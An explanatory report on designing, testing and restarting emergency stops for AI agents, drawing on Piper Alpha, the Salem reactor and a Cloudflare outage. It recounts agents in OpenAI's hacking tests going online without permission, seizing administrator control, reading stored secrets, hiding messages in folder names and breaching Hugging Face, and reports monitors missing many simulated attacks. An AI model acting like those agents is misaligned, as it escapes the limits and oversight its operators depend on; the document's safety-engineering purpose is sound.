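Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, an explosion there started fires that killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent oil into the same pipeline to shore. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, a shutdown valve on Piper Alpha's part of the line seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other two flowed backwards onto the burning platform. The oil fed a fire around the gas pipelines, and the first of these burst at about 10:20.

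Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. Steve Rae, a survivor whose account appears in National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), said that Claymore's manager waited for permission from the company's emergency centre onshore. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* adds that the crews of both platforms could see the fire but did not feel empowered to stop without instructions from shore. The platforms' managers had never trained together for the loss of one platform. The procedures relied on communication between the platforms, which the explosion had cut.

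An earlier stop might not have saved Piper Alpha. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but that releasing the gas from the pipelines almost certainly would not have, because the pipelines held too much gas to empty in time. The crews would have had to stop the oil within 20 minutes of the explosion to keep the first gas pipeline from bursting.

Agents that pass work to one another can have the same problem. Suppose an ordering agent sends invoices to a payment agent. If the payment agent is malfunctioning, the ordering agent's owner should be able to stop the ordering agent without asking head office. The owner also needs a standing instruction to stop it if the person who normally decides can't be reached.

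Whoever has the authority to stop an agent also needs the means to do it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. The missing element was mostly the authority to stop the system for economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents. Incident reports may leave out some stops, so the 80% could be too high.

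### OpenAI's decision of 27 June 2026

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. According to the company's technical report, responders traced the activity to a test of its models' hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Still, tracing the alert to a test showed only where the activity came from, not whether the agents were staying within the test's limits.

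The next decision was slow. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 5:37 p.m. At about 2:43 p.m., agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. However, responders connected the alert to the tests only later, so they may not have known at first what to pause.

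### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof from pausing an activity to letting it continue. Its monitors now read models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed evidence that the test was safe to let it continue.

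The rule still depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time. Axios reports that the company's broader aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the company has told members of Congress about this work.

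OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that stops models faster. A central service tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The service is fail-safe, so the models' output also stops if the service goes down.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. With another 30 minutes for the decision, an agent could run for an hour after detection and still be within the company's targets. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours.

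Before copying the 30 minutes, a builder should check how fast the agent does harm. The payment agent from the earlier examples loses $6,000 a minute when it malfunctions, or $180,000 in half an hour. For that agent, the alarm should pause payments immediately, and staff can then take 30 minutes to find out whether the alarm was false. If it was, the pause costs $50 a minute in late payments, or $1,500 in total.

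### How likely harm must be to justify a stop

A simple rule shows how much evidence a stop needs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is doing real harm, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the loss that a needed stop avoids. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the stop is wasted if the agent is harmless. Leaving the agent running has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when:

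*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With a *C* of $5,000 and an *L* of $95,000, the threshold is 5%. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of real harm. Leaving the agent running has an expected cost of $19,000, and stopping it has an expected cost of $4,000. The engineer should stop the agent even though it is probably working properly.

Even an alarm that is usually false can justify a stop. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitor raises an alarm on 95% of days with a fault and 1% of days without one. Over 100,000 days, the monitor would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only 8.7% of its alarms would be true, but that is above the 5% threshold for stopping the agent.

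**When the loss is unknown**, the engineer can calculate how large it would have to be to justify a stop. At a 2% chance of harm and a *C* of $5,000, a stop is worthwhile if it would avoid a loss of more than $245,000. Judging whether the agent could do that much damage is often easier than estimating the damage.

The engineer should use the average loss, including rare disasters. Suppose a fault costs $10,000 nine times out of ten and $1 million the tenth time. The average is $109,000, which gives a threshold of 4.4%. Using the typical loss of $10,000 would give 33%, and the engineer would ignore many alarms that justified a stop. A firm cap on losses makes the estimate easier. If payments are the only danger and the bank pays out no more than $10,000 an hour, an hour's delay can cost at most $10,000.

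*L* includes only the loss that the stop can prevent. According to Macleod and Richardson, *L* was large for the oil flowing to Piper Alpha but close to zero for the gas.

**An agent that runs a vital service** can have a much higher threshold for stopping. If a needless stop of an agent that routes emergency calls would do four times as much harm as a needed stop would prevent, the threshold is an 80% chance that the agent is faulty. Below that, staff would have to leave it running, even if it was probably faulty. The rule uses only the ratio of *C* to *L*, so nobody has to put a price on a life to apply it.

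Making the stop less harmful is better than accepting such a high threshold. If human dispatchers can take over at once, a needless stop might do only a twenty-fifth of the harm that a needed one prevents, which would lower the threshold to about 4%. An agent whose sudden stop would do serious harm needs a backup before it goes into service.

A short pause is also justified at a lower chance of harm than a long stop. If the $5,000 stop can begin with a 10-minute pause that costs $500, and 10 minutes is long enough to find out what is wrong, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of harm is about 0.5% or higher.

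### Anyone, named officers or two people

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. An agent's builder could adopt the same rule, name officers who may stop the agent, or require two people to agree. The table compares these rules using the $5,000 and $95,000 from the previous example. It assumes one real emergency a year, officers who each respond to 90% of emergencies, and a 1% chance that any given person stops the agent needlessly in a year. For the last row, it assumes that everyone leaves the decision to someone else in 1% of emergencies.

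| Who may stop the agent | Emergencies with no stop | Needless stops a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 10% | 0.01 | $9,550 |
| Either of two officers | 1% | 0.02 | $1,050 |
| Two officers, who must agree | 19% | Almost none | $18,050 |
| Any of 50 employees | 1% | 0.5 | $3,450 |

Requiring two people to stop the agent is the most harmful rule here, because one person's absence prevents a stop. It almost eliminates needless stops, but those do much less harm than a missed emergency.

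The table doesn't include the time it takes to find an officer. If an employee notices wrongful payments and needs three minutes to reach someone with authority, the payment agent loses another $18,000. This delay is a reason to let anyone stop the agent, especially if an officer reviews the stop quickly. If each needless stop lasts only 10 minutes and costs $500, the total for the last row falls to $1,200.

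Relying on one officer is also risky because that person may fail to act, as happened on Piper Alpha. According to Human Factors 101, the platform's manager appeared to be in shock and did not take charge. The public inquiry found that an instruction to escape might have significantly reduced the deaths among men sheltering in the living quarters, according to the government's summary in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. An officer therefore needs a deputy who takes over if the officer has not acted within a set time, without having to establish why.

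For most agents, the builder should combine the rules. Anyone who works with the agent may pause it, and the officer on duty decides whether the pause was needed. The officer may also take stronger measures alone, such as revoking credentials. The builder should apply the two-person rule only to steps that could seriously harm others, such as cutting power to a shared server room, and to turning off a protection.

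The officer should not be someone who mainly stands to lose from a stop. A project manager with a deadline feels the effects of a needless stop the same day, while the harm from failing to stop the agent may fall on customers or another company. Managers can reduce the pressure to keep the agent running by promising in writing not to punish anyone for a needless stop made in good faith.

### Checking who sent the stop

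If anyone can stop the agent, an impostor can too. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) in which a stranger copied an owner's display name. Users can usually change their display names at will, so a display name doesn't prove who someone is.

The stranger's order to shut down was probably less harmful than the orders to delete files and hand over privileges. A forged stop causes a loss of *C*, while refusing a genuine stop can cause a loss of *L*. A stop should therefore need much weaker proof of identity than an order to delete files or change permissions. The stop-only key on each engineer's phone follows this principle.

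The builder can use two levels of proof:

- An unverified person can pause the agent. The pause alerts the officer on duty, who decides whether to keep it in force.
- A person with a valid key can stop the agent for as long as necessary and start the stronger measures.

If each false stop costs $500, a prankster who sends one an hour costs the company $12,000 a day. The officer should be able to block that sender, or temporarily accept only stops with a valid key. The system should not start requiring keys automatically after a certain number of false stops, because an attacker could send that many to shut out genuine callers without keys.

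An attacker might also record a genuine signed order and resend it later. To prevent this, the signed message should include the agent's name and the time, and the relay should reject old messages. A relay with a wrong clock would then reject genuine stops too, so every rejection should raise an alarm, and the button on the office wall should work without a clock.

Orders can also come from outside the company. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An impostor could also claim to be calling from a government or a bank, so staff should verify the order by calling back on a number they already had. They can pause the agent while they check, but should not do anything more disruptive until they have made that call.

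### Automatic trips

The office agent could have three trips, each with its own limit.

| Trip | Example limit | What it catches | Likely cause of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $5,000 in an hour | Large payments and slow, steady losses | Several large invoices due at once |
| Rate | 15 record changes in a minute | Loops and mistakes repeated in bulk | A backlog after an outage |
| Lost contact | 60 seconds without a signal | A failure that cuts off the operator | A harmless network fault |

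A spending limit that stops the agent automatically can catch a fault that looks normal from minute to minute. If the research system in Hemingway's account spent its $47,000 at a steady rate over the eleven days, a limit of $500 a day would have stopped it in about three hours. The limit should count money as soon as the agent commits it, because a supplier's bill may arrive weeks later.

If Piper Alpha's neighbouring platforms had been under orders to stop pumping oil after five minutes without contact with it, they would have begun shutting down at about 10:05 p.m., 15 minutes before the first gas pipeline burst. The same orders would have stopped production whenever a radio fault lasted more than five minutes. Heartbeats, described earlier, give an agent the same protection, but they also stop its work when only the connection has failed.

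A trip can also use an AI monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour, but these monitors miss some kinds of attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. Running the same monitor more often would do little to catch the attacks it always missed. A spending limit doesn't depend on judging the agent's behaviour, so it can stop an agent whose actions the monitor doesn't flag.

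### False trips

Setting a limit just above normal activity can cause frequent false trips. Suppose the office agent changes an average of four customer records a minute, at random times. A limit of 10 changes in any clock minute would stop a healthy agent about four times a day. Raising the limit to 15 would reduce this to about once every 20 weeks.

The higher limit lets a faulty agent make 5 more wrong changes before it stops, or 10 if the fault runs across two clock minutes. If each change costs $50 to repair, this adds at most $500 to the cost of a real fault. If each false trip costs $500, the lower limit costs about $2,000 a day in false trips. Real work tends to arrive in bursts, so the builder should record several weeks of normal activity, including the end of a month, before choosing a limit.

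Using more than one monitor can also help. The next table assumes that each monitor gives a false alarm on 1% of days and misses 5% of faults, and that the monitors make their mistakes independently.

| The agent stops when | Days with a false trip | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| A single monitor raises an alarm | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two monitors does | 2% | 0.25% |
| Both of two monitors do | 0.01% | 9.75% |
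| At least two of three monitors do | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree before stopping the agent gives far fewer false trips than a single monitor and also misses fewer faults. The advantage shrinks if the monitors share a weakness, such as reliance on the same AI model. Reaching a firm limit, such as one on total spending, should stop the agent without a second monitor's agreement, because it would be dangerous to let the other two outvote it.

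### Why people disable protections

People often take the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they cook, because they have to put up with every false alarm and may never have a fire. The staff who work with an agent have a similar reason to turn off its automatic stops.

Their reasoning may even be correct for each alarm. With a limit of 10 record changes a minute, the office agent has almost 1,500 false trips a year. If it also has one real fault a year, the chance that a trip is real is about 0.07%, far below the 5% threshold. With a limit of 15, it has between two and three false trips a year, and the chance rises to about 28%. Staff then have good reason to take each trip seriously.

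A safeguard can also be dangerous. Piper Alpha's fire pumps were meant to draw in seawater automatically, but they could injure a diver near the intakes, so the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time, including the night of the disaster, when smoke and fire kept anyone from reaching them.

Macleod and Richardson think the water might have cooled the pipelines and prevented or delayed the first burst. This is uncertain because the explosion may have damaged the system. Tests three years earlier had also found 40% to 50% of the spray nozzles blocked, according to Human Factors 101. Other platforms protected their divers by switching off automatic starting only while someone was working close to the intakes.

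An agent's owner may have an equally good reason to override a trip, for example when the company has to pay hundreds of invoices in one day. The override should expire at the end of that day, so that the normal limit returns automatically. It should raise the limit rather than remove it, and leave the other trips active. Two people should approve it, and the agent's main screen should show every override in force, with its owner and expiry time.

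If staff ask for the same override every week, the limit is probably wrong and the builder should change it. The agent must not be able to approve an override or change a limit itself. If it asks for a higher limit because an automatic stop is delaying its work, staff should check the work before they answer, since a malfunctioning agent would reach the limit too.

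## Testing the channel before it is needed

The agent's main screen can show when staff override a limit, but a halt channel can also stop working without anyone touching it. Because a kill switch normally does nothing, nobody discovers the fault until they need the switch. A rate limiter acts often enough for its faults to surface within days.

Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells agent controls, gives examples of how this happens. A change to how agents renew their tokens makes the revocation command return an error that nobody reads. An upgrade changes how the agent program registers sub-agents, so the stop command no longer reaches them. The company moves the agent to a host where the termination command is only advisory. None of these changes necessarily raises an alarm.

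Past incidents provide little evidence about whether built-in technical kill switches work, because people have rarely used them. In the 241 AI incidents in Perez's sample that someone stopped, these switches were the least used of five methods.

### How often to test

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the standard approximation for equipment with hidden faults:

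average chance of failure on demand = λ*T* / 2

Here λ is the number of hidden faults a year that would prevent a stop, *T* is the time between tests in years, and "on demand" means when someone needs the channel. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a hidden fault lasts until the next test or the next emergency. It is about equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the time between tests.

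With 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years, the results are:

| Time between tests | Average chance that the channel fails |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 100 |
| 3 months | 1 in 400 |
| 1 month | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 week | 1 in 5,200 |

Frequent tests also help against shared faults, if the tests can reveal them. By Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, which use the beta-factor model, two channels that share 10% of their faults both fail in about one in 900 emergencies with yearly tests, and about one in 11,900 with monthly tests. The yearly figure is slightly worse than the earlier estimate of one in 925 because hidden faults build up in both channels at the same time until the next test.

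The approximation holds only when emergencies are much rarer than tests. If an agent needs an emergency stop every month, an emergency will usually reveal a fault in the channel before a yearly test does.

It also holds only if each test reveals every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call that assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because provoking a real upset is often impractical or dangerous. HSE gives the example of a valve that gets a full test every four years and fails 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months lowers this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because they cannot reveal some faults. If monthly tests of an agent's channel can reveal only three-quarters of its faults and a yearly test finds the rest, the channel fails about once in 320 emergencies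 rather than once in 1,200.

The fault rate is the hardest number to know. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand, is mainly oriented towards hardware. Hardware wears out gradually, whereas software usually breaks because someone changed it or something it depends on. A builder should therefore test after every such change, as well as on a schedule. If changes cause a hidden fault every two years, monthly tests leave about a 1 in 48 chance that the channel will fail when it is needed.

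A run of successful tests is weak evidence that hidden faults are rare. Even if they arose three times a year on average, a channel would have a 5% chance of going a year without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02 a year would take about 150 years of fault-free service from one channel, or three years from 50 agents with identical channels.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

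Regular use doesn't guarantee that a kill switch will work in a new situation. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage that began with a security fix. The company filters and delivers traffic for other firms' websites, and on 5 December 2025 its engineers were gradually enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed software flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so the engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch that disables individual traffic rules.

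Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure. But nobody had used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. The code that processed the results then crashed because it tried to read a record that the skipped rule had not created. This error had been in the code for many years.

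The order reached Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. The affected customers' sites, which accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic, returned error messages for about 25 minutes. Automated alerts flagged the incident after three minutes, but engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse the change.

The builder of a halt channel should list every kind of work the channel may have to stop, such as scheduled jobs, sub-agents and runs waiting for approval, and test stopping each one. The test should also cover the programs that keep running after the halt. For example, an accounting system might crash if the agent's daily file never arrives.

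Cloudflare now releases settings of this kind gradually and automatically reverses them if errors rise. An emergency stop has to reach every server at once, because a stop that reached 1% of them first would leave the other 99% running. But a builder can still release changes to the halt channel itself gradually.

### A test programme

Tests that take little effort can run often and catch most faults, which leaves fewer for the more demanding tests to find. The intervals below are a starting point for the office agent.

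| Test | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Component check | Daily and after every change | Expired keys, a relay that ignores commands |
| Full stop on a copy | Monthly and after every change | Surviving sub-agents, actions that finish late |
| Unannounced stop in live service | Every 3 to 12 months | Differences between the copy and the live system, slow decisions |
| Drill with something missing | Twice a year | Shared dependencies, reliance on one person |

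**Component checks** test one part at a time, and software can run most of them. They should include tests of what happens when a value is missing. The agent in Hemingway's sample code stops when the stop flag is set but keeps running if the flag is removed, and only a check that removes the flag would reveal this. To check revocation, the software can create a spare credential, revoke it and try to use it.

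Testing a full stop requires a copy of the agent with its own accounts and a dummy bank. Using a real model in the test can hide a fault in the channel. Gemini usually stopped when told to in Munirathinam's tests, so it could pass even if the mechanism behind the order did nothing. It is better to replace the model with a script that keeps requesting actions and ignores every message. Obedience tests like those of Biyani and colleagues help in choosing a model but do not test the channel.

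Khan tested agent frameworks without any model. Each tool wrote a line to a log when its action took effect, so any line logged after the stop meant the stop had failed. In one framework, the timeout error appeared only after the late action had taken effect. Because a tool on a separate thread can keep running after a cancellation, the test copy of the agent should run each tool exactly as the live agent does.

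The tester should also test each channel with all the others switched off, because a working channel can hide a broken one. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists redundant channels among the places where tests miss faults. At the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, a manual shutdown hid the failure of the automatic one.

**Unannounced stops** test people as well as equipment. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown drills in live service to measure response time and check that revocation works. But if everyone knows when the drill will happen, it doesn't test whether staff can detect a problem and decide to stop the agent. To test that, a test controller could make the agent send 30 one-cent payments a minute to another of the company's own accounts and wait for someone to notice.

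Replaying an old incident is safer but tests less. Axios reports that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is evidence about detection, but it doesn't show that responders would have stopped the agents. They received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

Drills in which something is made unavailable are the best way to check the dependency map. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both of the company's outages that winter, and its emergency access routes served only a handful of people. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

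The controller of such a drill can simulate a login outage without shutting down the real service, either by blocking the engineers' laptops from reaching it or by disconnecting the office from the internet. To simulate the chief operator's absence, the controller takes that person's phone, and a deputy works from the emergency card.

A drill for the power cutoff must include the backup supplies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The SANS Institute suggests asking when the organisation last replaced all its credentials "for real rather than on paper".

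Outsiders should also try to defeat the channel, because its builders tend to test the failures they anticipated. Axios reports that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### What to measure

The tester should write down what counts as a pass before running the test, as a post on Instrumentation Tools' *Proof testing* page advises for industrial equipment. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to accept whatever the result is.

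| Measure | Source of the reading | Limit for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt, median and worst | Bank's record of the first and last planted payments | The time allowed by the harm budget |
| Actions after the signal | Bank and relay records | Only payments already under way, or six with the relay disabled |
| Surviving processes | Operating system's list on every machine | None after 15 seconds |
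| Valid credentials | Repeated attempts to use each one | None after 5 minutes |

The median response time alone can mislead. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You? (2026)* timed how long models directing a humanoid robot took to respond to an operator's commands. GPT-4o-mini had a shorter median than Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.4 seconds versus 5.9), but the slowest 5% of its responses took more than 13.0 seconds, compared with 8.5 for Gemini. In an earlier run with Claude, response times rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85.0 seconds late in it, so some tests should take place after the agent has been working for hours.

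Finding the slow cases takes many runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the slowest 5% of cases, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Software can run that many tests on the copy overnight, and the few live tests show whether the copy is realistic.

The number of actions an agent takes after the signal also needs a limit. *The Bureaucracy of Speed (2026)* gives two upper bounds on how many actions an agent can take after a revocation. One is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the token's lifetime, which comes to 150 payments for the payment agent with a 5-minute token. The other, for a token with limited uses, is the number of uses left. If the agent exceeds the bound in a test, it has a route around the check, and the builder has to find it.

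### Confirming a stop from outside

Each of the usual signs of a stop covers only part of the agent's work, as a comparison by Zhu and Wang makes clear.

| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation | A service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | The work itself, sub-agents, messages already sent |
| Exited process | One process has ended | Remote tasks, queued jobs, credentials held elsewhere |
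| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it, work already accepted |
| Nothing unfinished at one service | That service has closed its part | Messages on their way between services |

Messages in transit are easy to miss. One service can correctly report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the receiving service can correctly report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Comparing the total sent with the total received solves this. If the first service has sent 40 messages and the second has received 39, one is still on its way.

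A tester can confirm a stop without asking the agent as follows:

1. From an account the agent cannot use, list the processes on every machine where it or its sub-agents ran.
2. Read each outside service's own records for actions after the signal.
3. Try every old credential repeatedly, for at least as long as the provider's slowest revocation takes.
4. Compare the numbers of messages sent and received.
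5. Keep watching until the next scheduled job and the longest retry delay have passed.

The clocks need checking first. If the bank's clock runs 20 seconds slow, ten payments made just after the halt signal will appear to have come before it.

Under Zhu and Wang's method, the result is indeterminate if a service doesn't answer, however long the tester waits. In some tests, the tester should also leave one harmless process running on purpose, because a faulty check that always reports "stopped" would pass every other test.

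### The cost and risk of live tests

If a live test halts the payment agent for 10 minutes, it costs $500 in late payments. Let *c* be the cost of a test, *D* the number of emergencies a year and *L* the loss when the channel fails in one. Tests and failures together then cost *c*/*T* + λ*TDL*/2 a year, which is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*DL*))

Suppose an emergency occurs once every five years and a failed halt lets the agent run for another half-hour, costing $180,000. The best interval between live tests is about 14 months if cheaper tests miss one fault every 50 years, and about 12 weeks if they miss one every two years.

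A live test can also cause the kind of damage it is meant to prevent, as Cloudflare's kill switch did. The first live test should therefore follow a successful test on the copy, involve a single agent at a quiet hour, and have someone standing by who can reverse the halt. If the agent routes emergency calls, human dispatchers need to be at work before the test starts. A test that cuts power also requires spare equipment, because some machines may not restart.

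Staff may also mistake a real emergency for a drill. A code word meaning "this is real" helps prevent this, and the test controller should end the drill as soon as they hear it. The other channels should stay in service during a live test, and tests that disable them should run on the copy.

### An acceptance sheet

A reviewer who did not build the channel can use the following sheet to decide whether the agent may go into service.

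| Question | Evidence to ask for | Result that fails the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work without the agent's cooperation? | A stop of a script that ignores all messages | The script keeps acting |
| Does it stop every kind of work? | A dated result for each kind, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs | An untested kind, or more actions than the calculated bound |
| Is it fast enough? | Median and worst of at least 59 runs | The worst time exceeds the harm budget |
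| Does each channel work alone? | Stops on the copy with the others disabled | A channel that works only alongside another |
| Does it work when something is missing? | Drills without the network, the login service and the chief operator | Nobody could stop the agent in one of them |
| Are the credentials dead? | Repeated attempts at every service | One still works after the deadline |
| Can outsiders confirm the stop? | A test with a process left running on purpose | The check reports "stopped", or a real stop remains indeterminate |
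| Does the agent stay stopped? | Records through a reboot and the next scheduled job | It starts again without a person's order |
| Are the results current? | Dates of the last change and the last full stop | A change since that stop |

One failed test should be enough to reject the channel, because passing the other tests won't stop an agent that has found the weakness. The same rule applies once the agent is in service. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk (2026)* proposes that if a system can no longer be shut down safely, its operators must restore that ability before the system takes any further safety-relevant actions.

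Repairs need the same care. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the risk for a pair of channels that are tested yearly and take a month to repair. Taking both out of service whenever one needs repair adds 57 times as much risk as hidden faults do. Keeping the working channel in service adds about 1.4 times as much risk as hidden faults, and halting the protected equipment until the repair is complete adds none.

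## Deciding when a halted agent may resume

After an agent is halted, someone has to decide when it may resume. That person has more time than whoever stopped it, but is under pressure to get work moving again. Restarting too early can let the fault recur within days, as happened at a nuclear plant in 1983 and at OpenAI in 2026.

### Reset and restart

Releasing an emergency-stop button should not restart the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard numbered ISO 13850, requires that releasing the button be a deliberate act that only permits a restart. Starting the machine takes a separate command. Otherwise, a person who released the button at one end of a production line could start the line while a colleague was reaching into the other end.

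IDEC, which makes emergency stop buttons, says users must find out why someone pressed the button and confirm that the machine is safe before they reset the button. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says they must also do this reset at the button itself, not from a control room. A person standing at the button is more likely to see whether the danger has passed. An agent's operator has to check this through outside records, so the reset screen should show the latest entries from the relay and the bank. If two engineers have pressed stop, each press should need its own release, so that neither can cancel a stop the other made for a different reason.

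Restarting the office agent should require a credential that few people hold. This lock belongs on the start command rather than the stop button. IDEC notes that the standard advises against stop buttons that need a key to release them, because the key can injure the hand of someone pressing the button.

Requiring two people to agree suits a restart, because the agent stays halted if one of them can't be reached. It was the worst of the rules for stopping an agent, because a faulty agent would keep running while one of them was unreachable.

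Some protections let an agent resume without anyone deciding that it should. When the payment agent reaches the bank's cap of $10,000 an hour, its payments stop only until the next hour begins. Reaching the cap should therefore also trigger a halt that lasts until someone resets it. Lost contact is harder to handle, because one brief network fault may halt hundreds of healthy agents. The builder can let them resume automatically if contact returns within a few minutes, they stopped between transactions, and no other alarm has sounded.

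### The Salem reactor, February 1983

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the automatic shutdown system worked by opening two circuit breakers, either of which was enough to stop the reactor. On 22 February 1983, an electrical fault disrupted the water supply to Unit 1's steam generators. The system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. After assessing the fault for about 20 seconds, the operators shut the reactor down by hand at about the moment the automatic system should have done so. Because the reactor stopped, nobody noticed that the breakers had failed to open automatically.

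*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), a report by the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how the plant missed it. The plant reviewed the shutdown but had no formal procedure for doing so. Operators had cleared an alarm panel without noting what had set it off. A computer printout recorded the sequence of events, but nobody read it closely enough.

The plant restarted, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. The operators again shut the reactor down by hand within about 30 seconds, but took about half an hour to recognise that the automatic system had failed. Staff discovered the first failure only the next day, when questions from the NRC led them to re-examine the earlier printout. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, an abstract by NRC analysts, notes that the reactor was at low power both times and suffered no damage. The company's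 executives blamed an inexperienced operator and their own review procedure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A-panel reports on failure at plant in New Jersey* (1983).

Both breakers had worked on 20 February, two days before the first failure, so a recent success did not guarantee that they would work again. There had also been warnings from the plant's other reactor, where one breaker failed in a test in August 1982 and another failed to open in January 1983.

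Investigators had trouble establishing the cause because workers had lubricated and moved the suspect parts after the second failure, and the parts then worked every time. Dircks attributes the failures mainly to wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* adds that workers had applied an unapproved lubricant in January, which may have made the breakers stick.

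The reactor restarted within three days of the first failure but stayed shut for at least six weeks after the second. The NRC required new parts, better maintenance, retraining, and a test of the breakers in the 24 hours before every startup. In July 1983, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* extended the main lesson to all US nuclear plants by requiring them to understand both the cause of any unscheduled shutdown and the response of their safety equipment before restarting.

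The second half of that requirement is easy to overlook with an agent. If an engineer presses STOP because of strange payments, investigators will probably concentrate on the payments, but they should also check whether the automatic spending limit would have stopped the agent and, if not, why.

Under Salem's new procedure, the operations manager could approve a restart if the cause of the shutdown was clear and all the equipment had worked as designed. Otherwise, a review committee had to investigate, and the general manager decided whether to restart. Because operators had struggled to interpret the printout, a supervisor who understood it had to read it first.

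### OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026

OpenAI's agents used a software repository called Artifactory to download packages for their tests. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed it. According to OpenAI, responders found the next day that someone had created an unauthorised user and installed plugins that could run commands, which meant an intruder had administrator control. The responders took the repository offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

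| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the repository offline |
| 6 July, 1:16 a.m. | A rebuilt repository comes online, with the known flaw blocked and no shared credential |
| 6 July, 12:56 p.m. | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 12:06 a.m. | Agents reach the internet |
| 8 July, 4:01 p.m. | Agents start a new message board |
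| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

The repairs were sensible and dealt with the route that responders knew about. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI also deleted the messages the agents had left for one another. But the agents found another way out within 47 hours of the rebuild. Their new message board used folder names instead of file contents.

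Three facts available on 7 July would have justified waiting. The first was that the agents had taken administrator control, which is far outside what a package store is for. Blocking the flaw dealt with how they had done it but left open why they had tried and whether they would try again.

The company also had evidence that the agents were cooperating. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and so had the responders who let the test continue on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or did not grasp its importance. If OpenAI had held a restart review and asked every team what it had seen of these agents, it might have brought the reports together.

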